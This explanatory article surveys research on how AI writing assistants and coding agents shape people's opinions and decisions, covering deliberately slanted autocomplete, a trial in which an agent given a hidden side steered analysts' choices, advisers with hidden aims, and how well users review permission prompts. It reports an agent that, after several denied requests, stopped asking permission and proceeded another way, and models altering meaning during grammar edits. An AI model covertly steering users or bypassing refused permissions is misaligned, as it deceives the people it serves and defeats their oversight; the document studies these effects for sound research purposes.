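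The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. They chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have leaned against testing to begin with, making a shift in its favour harder to find.

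The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person who began a sentence with "In my view" might see a continuation calling for the death penalty to be illegal. The opinions of people with the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. Science News reports that about three quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

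Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to explain the shift, but named three possible causes. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. Any of these could affect someone who accepts no suggestions, since in the logs suggestions were also linked to the text people wrote themselves. The experiments also didn't test how long the shift lasts. If it fades within a day, it would matter less for people's convictions, but it would still appear in any essay or comment they had already posted.

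### Do warnings help?

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before the task that the suggestions would be biased, and told others right after it that they had been. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people sorted images made of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one kind of image. A warning that the AI could err made little difference in the first phase, when people who had read it got 32% of those images wrong, compared with 35% of people who had not. In the second phase, the warned group got 15% wrong and the other group 24%. Warned people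 could check the images for themselves, but an essayist who learns that an assistant is biased has no comparable way to work out which arguments they would have thought of without it.

A more specific warning may help, even where opinions are at stake. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans in conversations about economic policy. Some first read that its training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, and it persuaded people less when they saw it as biased. Those people knew that they were in a debate and which side ChatGPT might favour. Autocomplete looks like help with typing, so a writer who has been warned about it may watch for false statements but still follow its choice of subject.

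### Measuring the overlap

In a smaller experiment reported in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) looked for influence beyond topics and survey answers by comparing essays directly with AI suggestions. Forty-seven people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a wanted man waits for an old friend who has become a policeman. Each person then did two writing tasks, one with AI help and one without. The help was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative task, which was to rewrite the ending from the policeman's point of view.

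Two people writing about the same story will share many words even without seeing each other's text. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the unassisted essays with the suggestion, which those writers had never seen, as a baseline. One of their four measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It was 0.093 for essays written without the suggestion and 0.108 for essays written with it. Similarity in grammatical structure rose from 0.025 to 0.042, and a measure of matching sentiment rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity in meaning also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

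These differences are small, and the difference in shared words was barely statistically significant. Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where people saw a complete answer. With the outline, only the match in sentiment increased reliably. An outline may leave writers more room for their own ideas, but the two groups of writers also had different tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the task or the kind of help made the difference.

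These writers were more aware of the suggestions' influence than those in the autocomplete experiments. They reported using the suggestion in 37 of the 47 assisted tasks, more often for direction than for wording, and in 28 tasks they thought they would have answered differently without it. The suggestion appeared in its own panel, and the survey asked about it directly. People may find it easier to admit the influence of a separate text than of words inserted into their own sentences.

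Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that compares a draft with AI text as the user writes. Users paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars in a sidebar show how closely their draft matches it. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One saw the bar jump after pasting in AI text and found that helpful. Another tried to make the bars go down, and a third looked at the sidebar and concluded, "I could rely more on it".

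A meter like this could help a student who wants to avoid copying, but it is less useful against agenda setting. A writer can lower the bars by rephrasing a borrowed argument, as the writers in the replay interviews did without a meter. Someone who spends a paragraph rebutting a suggestion may score low on matching sentiment while fully accepting its choice of topic. Comparing the finished text with an outline made before the AI was switched on would come closer to showing whose ideas it contains.

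### Would ordinary assistants have the same effect?

The autocomplete experiments used assistants that the researchers had deliberately slanted. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. With a single hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete tool would probably have gone along with those writers. People who start with a firm position may therefore be fairly safe from the influence of an ordinary tool, but people who are still making up their minds may be less safe.

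Ordinary assistants can still move a text in directions the writer didn't choose. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the AI models weren't instructed to take sides. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

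These writers were unusually well placed to correct or reject the AI text, since they had just written down what they thought. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Readers who didn't know which version was the AI's rated the opinions in the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, warning them that AI tends to do this didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

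The study shows that the AI versions differed from people's own writing in a consistent direction, and that the difference remained when writers could edit freely. This doesn't prove that the AI paragraphs misrepresented anyone. A person who holds a firm opinion may write about it hesitantly, and the AI version may then be closer to what they think. In about half the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph had.

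That direction can change with the task. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an unslanted chatbot. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a strong view may have left more of the work to it. Röttger's writers had already stated a position for the AI to develop, which may be why their text became firmer instead of more neutral.

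Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and benefit from them. A writer would need to catch changes like these, but no student reviewed them, so the test doesn't measure how often writers do. A writer who thinks a tool has only corrected grammar has little reason to check whether the conclusion has a new condition.

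The essays in all these experiments were short and low-stakes. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task of about six minutes. A person writing a job application or a legal argument would probably read more carefully, and Röttger and colleagues accept that higher stakes could lead to more editing. Longer documents could weaken or strengthen the influence of suggestions, because the writer has time to return to a neglected point, but an early suggestion can also shape the plan for everything after it. The experiments are good evidence that being able to refuse suggestions doesn't guarantee that writers keep their own ideas in quick, low-stakes writing, such as many e-mails and online comments. They are weaker evidence about writing that someone spends longer revising, such as a speech redrafted over a week.

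### When a borrowed idea is a good one

Being influenced by suggestions can help writers. One writer in the replay interviews said of misinformation and hate speech, "Suggestions help me kickstart that thought." Mentioning those topics may improve an essay on social media. Röttger and colleagues found that readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and writers welcomed both changes. People also take ideas from books, colleagues and friends, and few would think a good point less valuable because someone else made it first.

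Slanted suggestions can even correct a bias. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people wrote about job candidates with AI suggestions and then proposed salaries. With neutral suggestions, or ones that stressed warmth, they proposed a significantly lower salary for a candidate called Jennifer than for one called John. When the suggestions described Jennifer as analytical and confident, the gap largely disappeared. The result was fairer, but it came about because someone else had chosen the words the evaluators were shown, and an employer could use the same method to widen the gap.

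Whether a suggested idea improves an essay depends partly on whether it replaces the writer's own points. Bhat and colleagues found that people with an assistant covered fewer topics as a group, which suggests that they left out some of their own points. A widely used assistant also reaches far more people than a friend giving advice. If many thousands of people get the same few suggestions, each essay may improve while the essays grow more alike. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found that readers perceived writers as more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics when the writers used AI.

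Letting writers choose the tool they like best may not solve this. In another study, Röttger and colleagues had the AI generate several versions of each paragraph and automatically picked the one likely to stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the shift towards more extreme positions from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the more faithful versions also sounded less clear and confident. A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its text would have reason to choose the less faithful versions.

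## Do experts who make the final call decide for themselves?

Most of the participants in those experiments wrote for a few minutes about a subject they had no special knowledge of. Professionals who use AI at work often have more time and training in the task, and they often have to sign the final report. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that an AI agent may write the code and do the calculations in such work, but the expert still makes the important decisions.

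*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Fifty analysts worked on a statistical question with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code on request. Coin flips decided which answers the agent would favour. Anthropic makes Claude Code and employs Joren and Tamkin, and Herdağdelen took part through the company's fellows programme.

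### One dataset, five judgement calls

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which offered a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of member farms had joined. The board wanted to extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to close it. Each analyst received data on the farms and had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They could also propose a one-year trial, according to 新智元's Chinese report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

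*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, along with the final recommendation. One of the four was how to measure "productivity", which the board hadn't defined.

| Decision | Options | Why the choice can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Extra fertiliser may raise the yield of a field without making it cheaper to produce |
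| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | Each method fails under different conditions |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Farms that signed up may benefit more than the rest would |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | A gain on a few large farms counts for more when production sets the weights |

Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms improved after joining with how much other farms improved over the same period. It removes lasting differences between the groups, such as better soil, but assumes that both would have improved at the same rate if no farms had joined. The adjusted-levels method compares the farms' productivity directly and corrects for recorded differences such as size. It misestimates the effect of joining if skilled farmers are more likely to join and nobody recorded their skill.

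Each of the four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元. If one measure gives 2% and the other gives 6%, the choice of measure determines whether the service passes the board's test. Two competent analysts could therefore make opposite recommendations from the same data without either making a mistake.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and each decision set which option the agent would lean towards. The agent received its side through a system prompt that the analysts didn't know about. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

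### What the coin flips measure

Neither option was wrong here, so the researchers could not count errors. Random assignment made it possible to measure the agent's influence instead, as it did with the slanted writing assistants.

Chance agreement is 50% even if experts strongly prefer one option. Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone, and the agent has no influence on them. Analysts will then agree with the agent 70% of the time when it favours yield per hectare and 30% of the time when it favours yield per unit of cost, which averages 50%. The average is the same for any starting preference.

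The analysts went with the agent's lean on 86% of the four analytical decisions. To turn agreement into an effect, let *x* be the share who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *y* the share who choose A when it favours B. With equally large groups,

agreement = (*x* + 1 − *y*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*x* − *y*) / 2

Agreement of 0.86 gives *x* − *y* = 0.72, the 72-point difference that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If the agent had no influence, a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand such trials (p < 0.001). Fifty people made four decisions each, for a total of 200. If all 200 were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points either way, but it is probably somewhat wider because decisions by the same person are related.

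The 72-point figure measures the agent's influence better than the 86% does, since some agreement is coincidence. If no analyst chose an option just to oppose the agent, 72% of the decisions depended on the coin flip and 28% would have been the same either way. Half of that 28% happened to match the agent's lean, and adding those 14 points to the 72 gives 86%.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

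Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other. The agent's disagreement probably explains most of this, because switching was 53 points less common when the agent agreed with them (p < 0.001), which implies a rate of about 7%. These figures probably come from a few dozen decisions, because in 77% of cases the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one.

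In 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to shape later judgements. That is consistent with how often the agent spoke first, but the researchers didn't vary who spoke first, so the trial can't separate the effect of going first from the effect of good arguments.

The researchers attributed the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An analyst could check each argument, find it sound and still have seen only one side's arguments, like the writers whose assistant mentioned only the harms of social media.

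### From the steps to the recommendation

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points. This missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.069), so the agent may have had no direct influence on this decision, or a substantial one. The researchers also tested whether the agent's lean made analysts recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The difference was 23 points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

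Despite these weaker results, the analysts may not have kept control of the recommendation. The board's threshold tied it to the estimate, which depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four analytical leans to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or closing the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

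Someone who knew how four coins had landed, and nothing about the analyst, could therefore have predicted most of the recommendations. The exact figure may be too high, because four coins can land in 16 ways and a rule based on at most 50 recommendations can fit one group of analysts better than it would fit the next. But it is plausible that advice has this kind of influence, because an adviser who decides what to measure and which farms to count has less need to argue about the conclusion.

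### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Because the group was small, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 14 points.

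The evidence doesn't establish classic subconscious manipulation, which is what Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result, according to 新智元. The researchers concealed the coin flips, but the agent argued openly, and the researchers don't settle whether analysts "were persuaded or went along". Someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. Nearly half of the analysts didn't rate the recommendation as mostly theirs, so many may have sensed the agent's part in it.

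The analysts may also have had an innocent reason for not mentioning the agent. An analyst who has to justify using difference-in-differences will normally talk about the method, whoever suggested it. Standard methods also have well-known justifications, so some analysts would have given the same reasons without the agent. The 77% figure needs to be compared with a baseline from people who never saw the agent's arguments, like the one Welzel and Vincent used for essays. Coincidence is less likely to explain the nearly identical wording.

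These explanations make the analysts look less careless, but they don't make the analysts' accounts more informative. Nobody suspected that a coin flip had decided in advance which way the agent would lean, and analysts who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others. A manager reading the justifications would have found sound reasons and little sign that the analysts would have given different ones if the coin had landed the other way. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

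### How far the result extends

The researchers told the agent in the trial to take a side, so it had stronger preferences than an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent might present both options or give way sooner, and analysts might then follow it less often. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data and one main agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative was fictional, so no farm would lose its service because of a careless choice.

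The analysts were qualified, but some had little experience. According to 新智元, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test on causal inference (using data to work out what causes what). KIberblick reports that just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less and that the group was new to farming as a subject. An agricultural economist who had spent a decade debating yield measures might have been harder to influence.

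Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the results, but they did so after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, because few reasonable choices of analysis could create or remove an effect that large. It matters more for a borderline result such as the 17-point effect on the final recommendation.

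IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent. The trial had 50 participants, all with relevant training, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Expertise did seem to matter in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a think-aloud study. Twenty professionals with varying experience of data science used an agent to complete a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even when this meant finishing less. This is compatible with the Greenfields result. Expertise helps people find invalid work, but the Greenfields agent recommended valid methods, so an expert looking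 for mistakes would have had no reason to object.

### The analysts who worked without the agent

Eleven other analysts did the Greenfields task without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those made with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

These percentages represent about six of 11 people and three of 50. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. But the 11 people chose to work without the agent and were not randomly assigned, so they may have been less practised at this kind of coding or different in some other way that affected their work. The percentage for this group is also very imprecise, because six out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%.

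The agent plausibly still prevented many errors, which complicates any complaint about its influence. A cooperative would probably prefer a sound analysis based on the agent's preferences to a broken one based on the analyst's own. However, an agent could improve every calculation in a report while also deciding what the report was about. The flaw count can't settle whether the agent should have made the judgement calls, because both options counted as sound.

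### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible, the agent gave honest reasons, and an hour is not long. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses little by taking the one the agent suggests, and could use the time saved to check the code. People routinely accept such suggestions from competent colleagues. The analysts also had no way of knowing that the suggestion was chosen by a coin flip. Fok and Weld propose judging people by their strategy, and by that standard the analysts may well have acted sensibly.

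This defence works best where the two options are different ways of answering the same question, but some of the Greenfields options answered different questions. Yield per hectare suits a cooperative that wants to grow more food on its land, while yield per unit of cost suits one whose members are struggling to pay their bills. An analyst can't use statistical skill to work out which of these the board cares about, but could ask the board or report both results. If the agent proposes one measure and the analyst agrees, the board may never learn that it had a choice.

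An analyst working alone might also pick a measure without telling anyone. The board would then get the analyst's choice instead of the agent's, which isn't obviously better. But the board hired the analyst for their judgement and can question them about it. If the analyst hasn't considered the alternative, though, they can do little more than repeat the agent's argument.

The defence also depends on the adviser sharing the user's aims. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which some advisers did not. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate options for everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred one by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three quarters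 of the people who used them called them helpful. Choosing a fitness tracker takes less expertise than choosing a statistical method, so analysts might have noticed bad advice more often. But the experiment suggests that finding an adviser helpful is weak evidence that it shares the user's aims.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a minister has formal authority over a department's policy, but if the minister has no time to study a file and signs what the officials recommend, the officials have real authority.

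In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Let *E* be the probability that the boss finds out, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed boss chooses alone. An uninformed boss approves the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough to make this better than guessing or doing nothing. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability

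(1 − *E*) × *e*

The agent in the trial always had a proposal, so *e* was close to 1 and the agent's real authority was about 1 − *E*. If the coins settled 72% of the analytical decisions, *E* was about 0.28, which would mean that analysts held a view firm enough to withstand the agent's arguments in just over a quarter of those decisions. The model fits the trial only loosely, because Aghion and Tirole's informed boss simply decides, whereas many analysts who had taken a side gave it up.

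The model also explains why a capable boss might choose to stay uninformed. Let *B* be the value to the boss of the best project, and *α* the share of that value the boss can expect from the subordinate's choice. Before the cost of the boss's own effort, the expected value is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Raising *E* from 0 to 1 therefore adds *B*(1 − *eα*). Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the boss, and the subordinate always has a proposal, worth 90 to the boss on average. Investigating everything personally then adds only 10. If the effort of investigating outweighs that gain, a rational boss will keep the right to decide but rarely use it. A better AI agent raises both *e* and *α*, which improves the results but leaves less reason to form an independent view.

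Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the things that increase subordinates' real authority. An expert who supervises several fast agents before a deadline has both problems. Another approval button would give this expert more formal authority, but no more time to work out what they think.

### When many experts use the same model

AI agents don't seem to lean at random when they aren't assigned a side. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent repeatedly without assigning it one, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. Across a profession, such leanings would be less likely to cancel out than the random ones in the trial.

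Suppose a board hires five analysts to work separately on a decision such as which productivity measure to use. If each is equally likely to choose either of two options, all five will agree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5). If they all use agents that lean toward the same option, and each analyst follows that lean 86% of the time, all five will agree about 47% of the time (0.86^5). The board may take five matching reports as strong confirmation, although much of the agreement comes from the agents' shared lean.

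The example probably exaggerates the change. An ordinary agent may be less persuasive than one told to take a side, and experts already share habits from textbooks and training. If 80% of analysts preferred the same option without any AI, five of them would all agree about 33% of the time.

Disagreement among experts can be useful information. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a study in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so anyone comparing them could see how much the results depended on the analysts' choices. If all 73 teams had taken the same advice about those choices, their results might have looked much more certain.

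The best evidence against the worry comes from the same researchers, who ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each on the immigration question with no human involved. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code varied them more. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

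This result is less reassuring for the Greenfields analysts, who had to choose one option per decision. An agent can try 53 models in every run and still recommend the same one each time a person asks. The agents also varied little on some choices. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes.

A shared leaning also has advantages. When every analyst makes the judgement calls differently, the answer a client gets depends partly on whom the client hired. Researchers can also study a widely used model's default choices and criticise them once for everybody, which is harder with the private habits of 73 teams. But readers can allow for a shared default only if they know it shaped the reports they are reading, and they could not have learned this from most analysts' explanations in the trial.

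The risk is greatest when a review relies on several separate reviewers to catch mistakes. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that shared defaults could create a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent. If several teams use the same agent to choose safety tests for a new model, they could all miss a danger that the agent's usual tests don't cover.

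## What does a high approval rate say about review?

The Greenfields analysts chose between options that were both sound, so the trial couldn't measure how well they caught errors. Permission prompts in coding agents allow a simpler test, because some commands are plainly dangerous and the user only has to refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

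Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. To find out what they might approve, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

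### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

The experiment measured a detection rate, which nobody can work out from an approval rate alone. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong or harmful, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false-rejection rate, meaning the share of good outputs that reviewers reject. Reviewers then rightly reject *e* × *d* of all outputs and wrongly reject (1 − *e*) × *f*. They approve the rest:

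approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

The errors they let through, as a share of all outputs, are

missed errors = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are harmful. The table compares three invented reviewers, the last of whom rejects commands at random.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Approval rate | Harmful commands missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
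| Careful | 100% | 1.0% | 97% | 0 |
| Weak | 13.6% | 2.8% | 97% | 17 |
| Random | 3% | 3% | 97% | 19 |

All three reviewers reject 30 of every 1,000 commands. An employer who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell them apart, but could learn a lot by having someone check the rejected commands. About 20 of the careful reviewer's 30 rejections would be harmful commands, compared with about three of the weak reviewer's and fewer than one of the random reviewer's.

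When errors are this rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how people treat harmless commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If 2% of commands were harmful both then and now, even a perfect reviewer would reject only 2% of commands for being harmful, so reviewers missing more harmful commands could explain at most half of the four-point rise to 97%.

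An approval rate is more informative about review when errors are common. Each rejection catches at most one faulty output, so the share of outputs that are faulty and approved is at least the error rate minus the rejection rate. If 10% of commands were harmful, users who approved 97% of commands would have approved at least 7 harmful ones in every 100.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives real values for all three quantities, from an experiment with many bad actions. In it, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. Those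 figures imply an approval rate of about 73%, with 157 missed errors per 1,000 actions.

If only 2% of the actions had been overreach and people had judged them equally well, they would have approved 93% of the actions and missed about eight errors per 1,000 actions. The approval rate would have been 20 points higher even though people reviewed no more carefully.

### Habit, rare errors and interruptions

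Habituation means responding less to something after encountering it repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain scans of people who saw the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual areas had already dropped by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and changing the warning's appearance helped counter the decline.

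Developers describe something similar. One interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was concerned about permissions at first, but then noticed that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". In their survey of 107 practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful with prompts over time and 20.6% said they approved by default, though nearly half said they read requests carefully. Some people become more cautious instead, like an interviewee who had read "horror stories" about agents.

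Researchers disagree about how much habituation explains people's tendency to dismiss security notices. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that some blame habituation, while others think people misunderstand the notices. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 attempt to replicate a habituation study. The replication added a cash incentive and didn't reproduce the original result.

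Users can misunderstand what they are letting an agent do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of file damage in that study. They are a less likely explanation for the testers' approvals, because the command the testers saw was clearly dangerous.

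A long run of harmless prompts may also change what people expect. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so training doesn't remove it.

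People could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other items hardly changed, but people became much readier to answer that nothing was there. The effect was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

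If the same thing happens with permission prompts, both *d* and *f* fall as harmful commands become rarer. Users then approve a larger share of both harmful and harmless commands, which raises the approval rate. After most approvals the work continues, which may reassure users that approving was right. The parallel is loose, because a searcher has to find a target among other items, whereas a prompt shows the user the command directly.

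Prompts also interrupt work that people use an agent to speed up. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Approving a prompt without reading it can be rational. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds and always reveals a harmful command. If the damage would take an hour to repair, reading saves time on average only when more than one command in 240 is harmful. If the command would destroy 40 hours of work, reading saves time even when only one in 9,000 is harmful, which is a reason to treat high-stakes commands differently.

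Repetition, reassurance and impatience all grow during a session, so the drop from 17% to 5% can't show which mattered most. The two percentages also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Some of those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been fast clickers from the start.

Tiredness within a session also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

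Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful either. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for the assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The rules may not have caused this difference, because they determined which prompts people saw and some of this group joined after random assignment ended. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all the designs, although those with standing rules let more overreach through.

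### Why people reject more plans than commands

Part of the gap between 39% and 3% may come from what counts as a rejection. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, watched 16 developers review plans in Claude Code and Codex. The agents produced 39 versions of their plans. Developers accepted 16 and asked for changes to 21, and the agents replaced the other two on their own. Three of the developers' responses were outright rejections. The rejection rate was therefore 54% counting every request for changes, but 8% counting only outright rejections. If Anthropic's 39% includes requests for changes, much of it may be ordinary editing.

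Plans also give people more to disagree with. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real coding sessions. In 27% of the breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something important unspecified. A plan can reveal such a misunderstanding before the agent starts work, while a command to list the files in a folder rarely will.

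Yan's results suggest that the content of a request strongly affects whether people approve it. Among people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Both actions were outside the task and appeared in the same kind of prompt, so neither the format nor the number of prompts explains the difference.

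Plans also give the user more information about what will happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. But more information doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who were clearly shown a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

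Refusing a command may also seem pointless. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about denying an agent several requests, after which it stopped requesting permission and carried on another way. Sending back a plan is more likely to change the whole job, and it wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet.

Users see plans less often than commands, so they may be less habituated to them, but they still don't always read them carefully. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just passing them through. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In another company's deployment, engineers approved 82% of plans, so a 39% rejection rate isn't typical of all tools.

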